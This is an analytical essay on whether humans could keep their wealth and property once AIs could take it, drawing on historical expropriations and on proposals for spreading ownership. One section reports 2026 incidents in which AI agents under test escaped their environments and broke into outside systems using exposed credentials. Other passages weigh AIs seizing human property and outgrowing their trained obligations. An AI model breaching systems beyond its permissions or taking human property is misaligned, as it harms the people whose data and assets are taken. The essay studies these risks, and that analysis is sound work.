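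This could work well against a single rogue AI. It would help less if most AIs wanted the humans' property and agreed on a legal way to take it. Estonia's assembly expropriated the German landlords without having to overthrow anyone. *Dos Capital* expects AIs to expropriate humans if humans don't lose their wealth fast enough by other means.

### Taxpayers and retirees

Patel thinks humans would begin with a lot of bargaining power because they own the chips, the capital and the factories, and because the first AIs able to do most office work would still struggle with physical labour. AIs that leased car factories and bought electricity from humans would grow faster than any that tried to build their own economy in the desert. Humans' bargaining power would shrink as AIs built their own factories and power plants.

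Patel compares the later relationship to the one between workers and pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly a fifth of it to support old people, most of them strangers. Workers pay because it is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating, not because they love every rich retiree. He concedes that they might leave if the tax were 99%.

But retirees can vote. Humans might keep that right too, but it would protect them only if the AIs in the army and civil service carried out the result. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) adds that nearly every developed country also supports disabled and destitute people. These groups are a better test than retirees because they have less political power, though many taxpayers have disabled or destitute relatives or fear becoming disabled or destitute themselves.

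Trammell and Ho think no law of nature prevents such transfers from continuing forever. When a rich person cheats on his taxes, the other rich people in effect organize against him, because their taxes pay for the courts that punish him. But Trammell and Ho also warn that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the arrangement. The size of the transfer matters too, because supporting the destitute takes a small part of national income, but humans who received 90% of all income would be asking AIs to accept something close to Patel's 99% tax.

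### Aristocrats who faded

Owners can also lose their position without anyone taking their property. Beren notes that landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power, so they ought to have been able to buy the new economy. Within one or two centuries they became minor players, even in many countries where nobody took their land by force.

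He thinks humans could fade in the same way. The best investments of the industrial age were factories and railways, and landowners knew little about either. Buying a piece of every company wouldn't fully solve this, because much of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't yet invest in. Managers also know far more about their company than shareholders do, which lets them keep some of the gains. AIs that ran companies would have an even larger advantage over human shareholders.

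Suppose total wealth grows by 10% a year and 5% of humans' remaining share passes to AIs each year. After 50 years, humans would own about 8% of everything but be nine times as rich as at the start. Beren expects most people to live better during such a decline, so it would hardly resemble an expropriation.

Humans might choose to give up some of their wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes placing AIs inside human-owned companies. If a company did well, its owner might pay the AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own purposes. But as AIs grew richer, humans would be less able to defend the wealth they had left. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AIs respect human property but the human share shrinks towards zero. They warn that the human and AI economies might still conflict over land, energy and minerals.

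### Advantages that no landlord had

Human owners could write the first laws that AIs live under, and include them in the AIs' training, before AIs have any power to object. White Rhodesians also wrote protections for themselves before giving up power, but the people who would have to obey those rules already existed and had opinions about them.

Humans also own the chips and power plants that AIs run on, whereas a landlord could evict a tenant but didn't own the tenant's brain. This ownership gives humans great power for as long as they can actually switch the machines off. *Against Coercion* proposes giving up some of that power so that AIs have something to lose.

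Developers can also try to shape what AIs want, which no Taiwanese landlord could do with his tenants. If they succeeded completely, AIs might protect human property even when they would gain by taking it. Borretti doubts that this would last, because a far more intelligent mind might come to see its obligations to humans as a compulsion it should get rid of. This is a guess, since nobody has observed such a mind, but it would be just as rash to assume that training will keep working on much more capable AIs.

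Finally, AIs needn't act as one group. Companies and governments with opposing interests will build them, and some AIs may have more in common with their human partners than with a rival's AIs, though many copies of one model might find it easy to act together. Armenians and Ugandan Asians also faced majorities that already saw them as outsiders, whereas AIs have no such history with humans yet.

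### Agents that went where they shouldn't

Several incidents in 2026 showed that developers' control over AIs was still imperfect. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* lists the main ones. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems during tests, using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. In September, OpenAI apologized to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites.

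In October India's cybersecurity agency said that AI agents being tested had read business records and personal data at Indian organizations. The agents used passwords and other credentials that people had left exposed. The victims learned of the intrusions only because the developers reported them. An official later said that the agents belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and that the damage was fairly limited, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*.

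These agents evidently didn't treat another organization's boundary as a reason to stop, which weakens the hope that AIs will respect property out of habit. But the agents were carrying out tasks or tests, and nothing suggests that they wanted to own what they found. Reading a file also doesn't take it away from its owner. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* points out that the Indian cases don't prove malicious intent.

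The incidents are weak evidence for or against Assadi's argument, because the agents had no property of their own to lose. We also can't use them to estimate how often agents misbehave, since the reports don't include the number of test runs that stayed within their limits. The most relevant detail may be that the victims noticed nothing, because an owner can't appeal to a court about an intrusion he doesn't know about.

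### Less time, and no second start

AIs could act faster than any past majority. Kenya's Asians had years to sell their shops, and even Amin gave Uganda's Asians 90 days to leave. India's cybersecurity agency reports that attackers using AI tools needed only a few hours to do damage that once took days (*Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Transferring the ownership of a whole economy would take longer than breaking into a computer, but human owners might still find out too late to respond.

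The families that Amin expelled could rebuild in Leicester because he had no power in Britain and their skills had value there. The grandchildren of Chinese landlords recovered partly because their families had passed on education and a habit of hard work. Skills, education and hard work would not help humans recover from losing everything to AIs if AIs did every job better and more cheaply. Those humans might also have no foreign country to go to. A single seizure could therefore be permanent, whereas many past owners or their descendants recovered at least part of what they had lost.

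### Giving people control of capital

Some proposals are meant to give humans a stronger claim before any of this happens. Trammell and Ho rank the main ones by how much control over capital they give people. Private philanthropy gives the least. A universal basic income is a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, so it gives people control only through their votes. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more, because the state owns shares and can collect dividends wherever a company moves. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves.

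A sovereign wealth fund gives every citizen a stake in the companies, but anyone who captures the state also gains control of the fund. Universal basic capital would make the seizure Borretti describes harder, because the government would have to take shares from every voter. At present, it could seize shares without much effect on most people's savings. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, either directly or through a fund.

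In June 2026 President Trump said he was exploring federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, parts of which the government could give to the public, according to *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*. Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to sell or accumulate such holdings, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. But that rule would also prevent anyone who expected a seizure from selling first.

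Spreading ownership among humans does less to protect them from AIs than from other humans, because AIs that own no shares wouldn't lose anything by taking human shares, even if every human held an equal amount. Owning shares would restrain AIs only if they held them in the same companies as humans and under the same rules, and even then they could try to cancel only the human shares.

In Trammell and Ho's most extreme option, each citizen would own some valuable equipment with a kill switch that could shut it down or destroy it. The switch is meant to let citizens threaten to stop the machines, much as workers can threaten to strike. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that devices for destroying vital infrastructure could be extremely dangerous.

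In the example at the start, seizing the property of idle owners destroyed 15% of income. If the owners could destroy another 60% before losing control, AIs would gain from a seizure only if humans received more than 75% of income. AIs would then leave humans alone if humans received half, because a seizure would cut the AIs' income from 50% to 25% of the original total. But if humans received 90%, a seizure would still raise the AIs' income from 10% to 25% of that total. The switches that let owners destroy this income would also have to work during a seizure, and by then AIs would probably maintain them.
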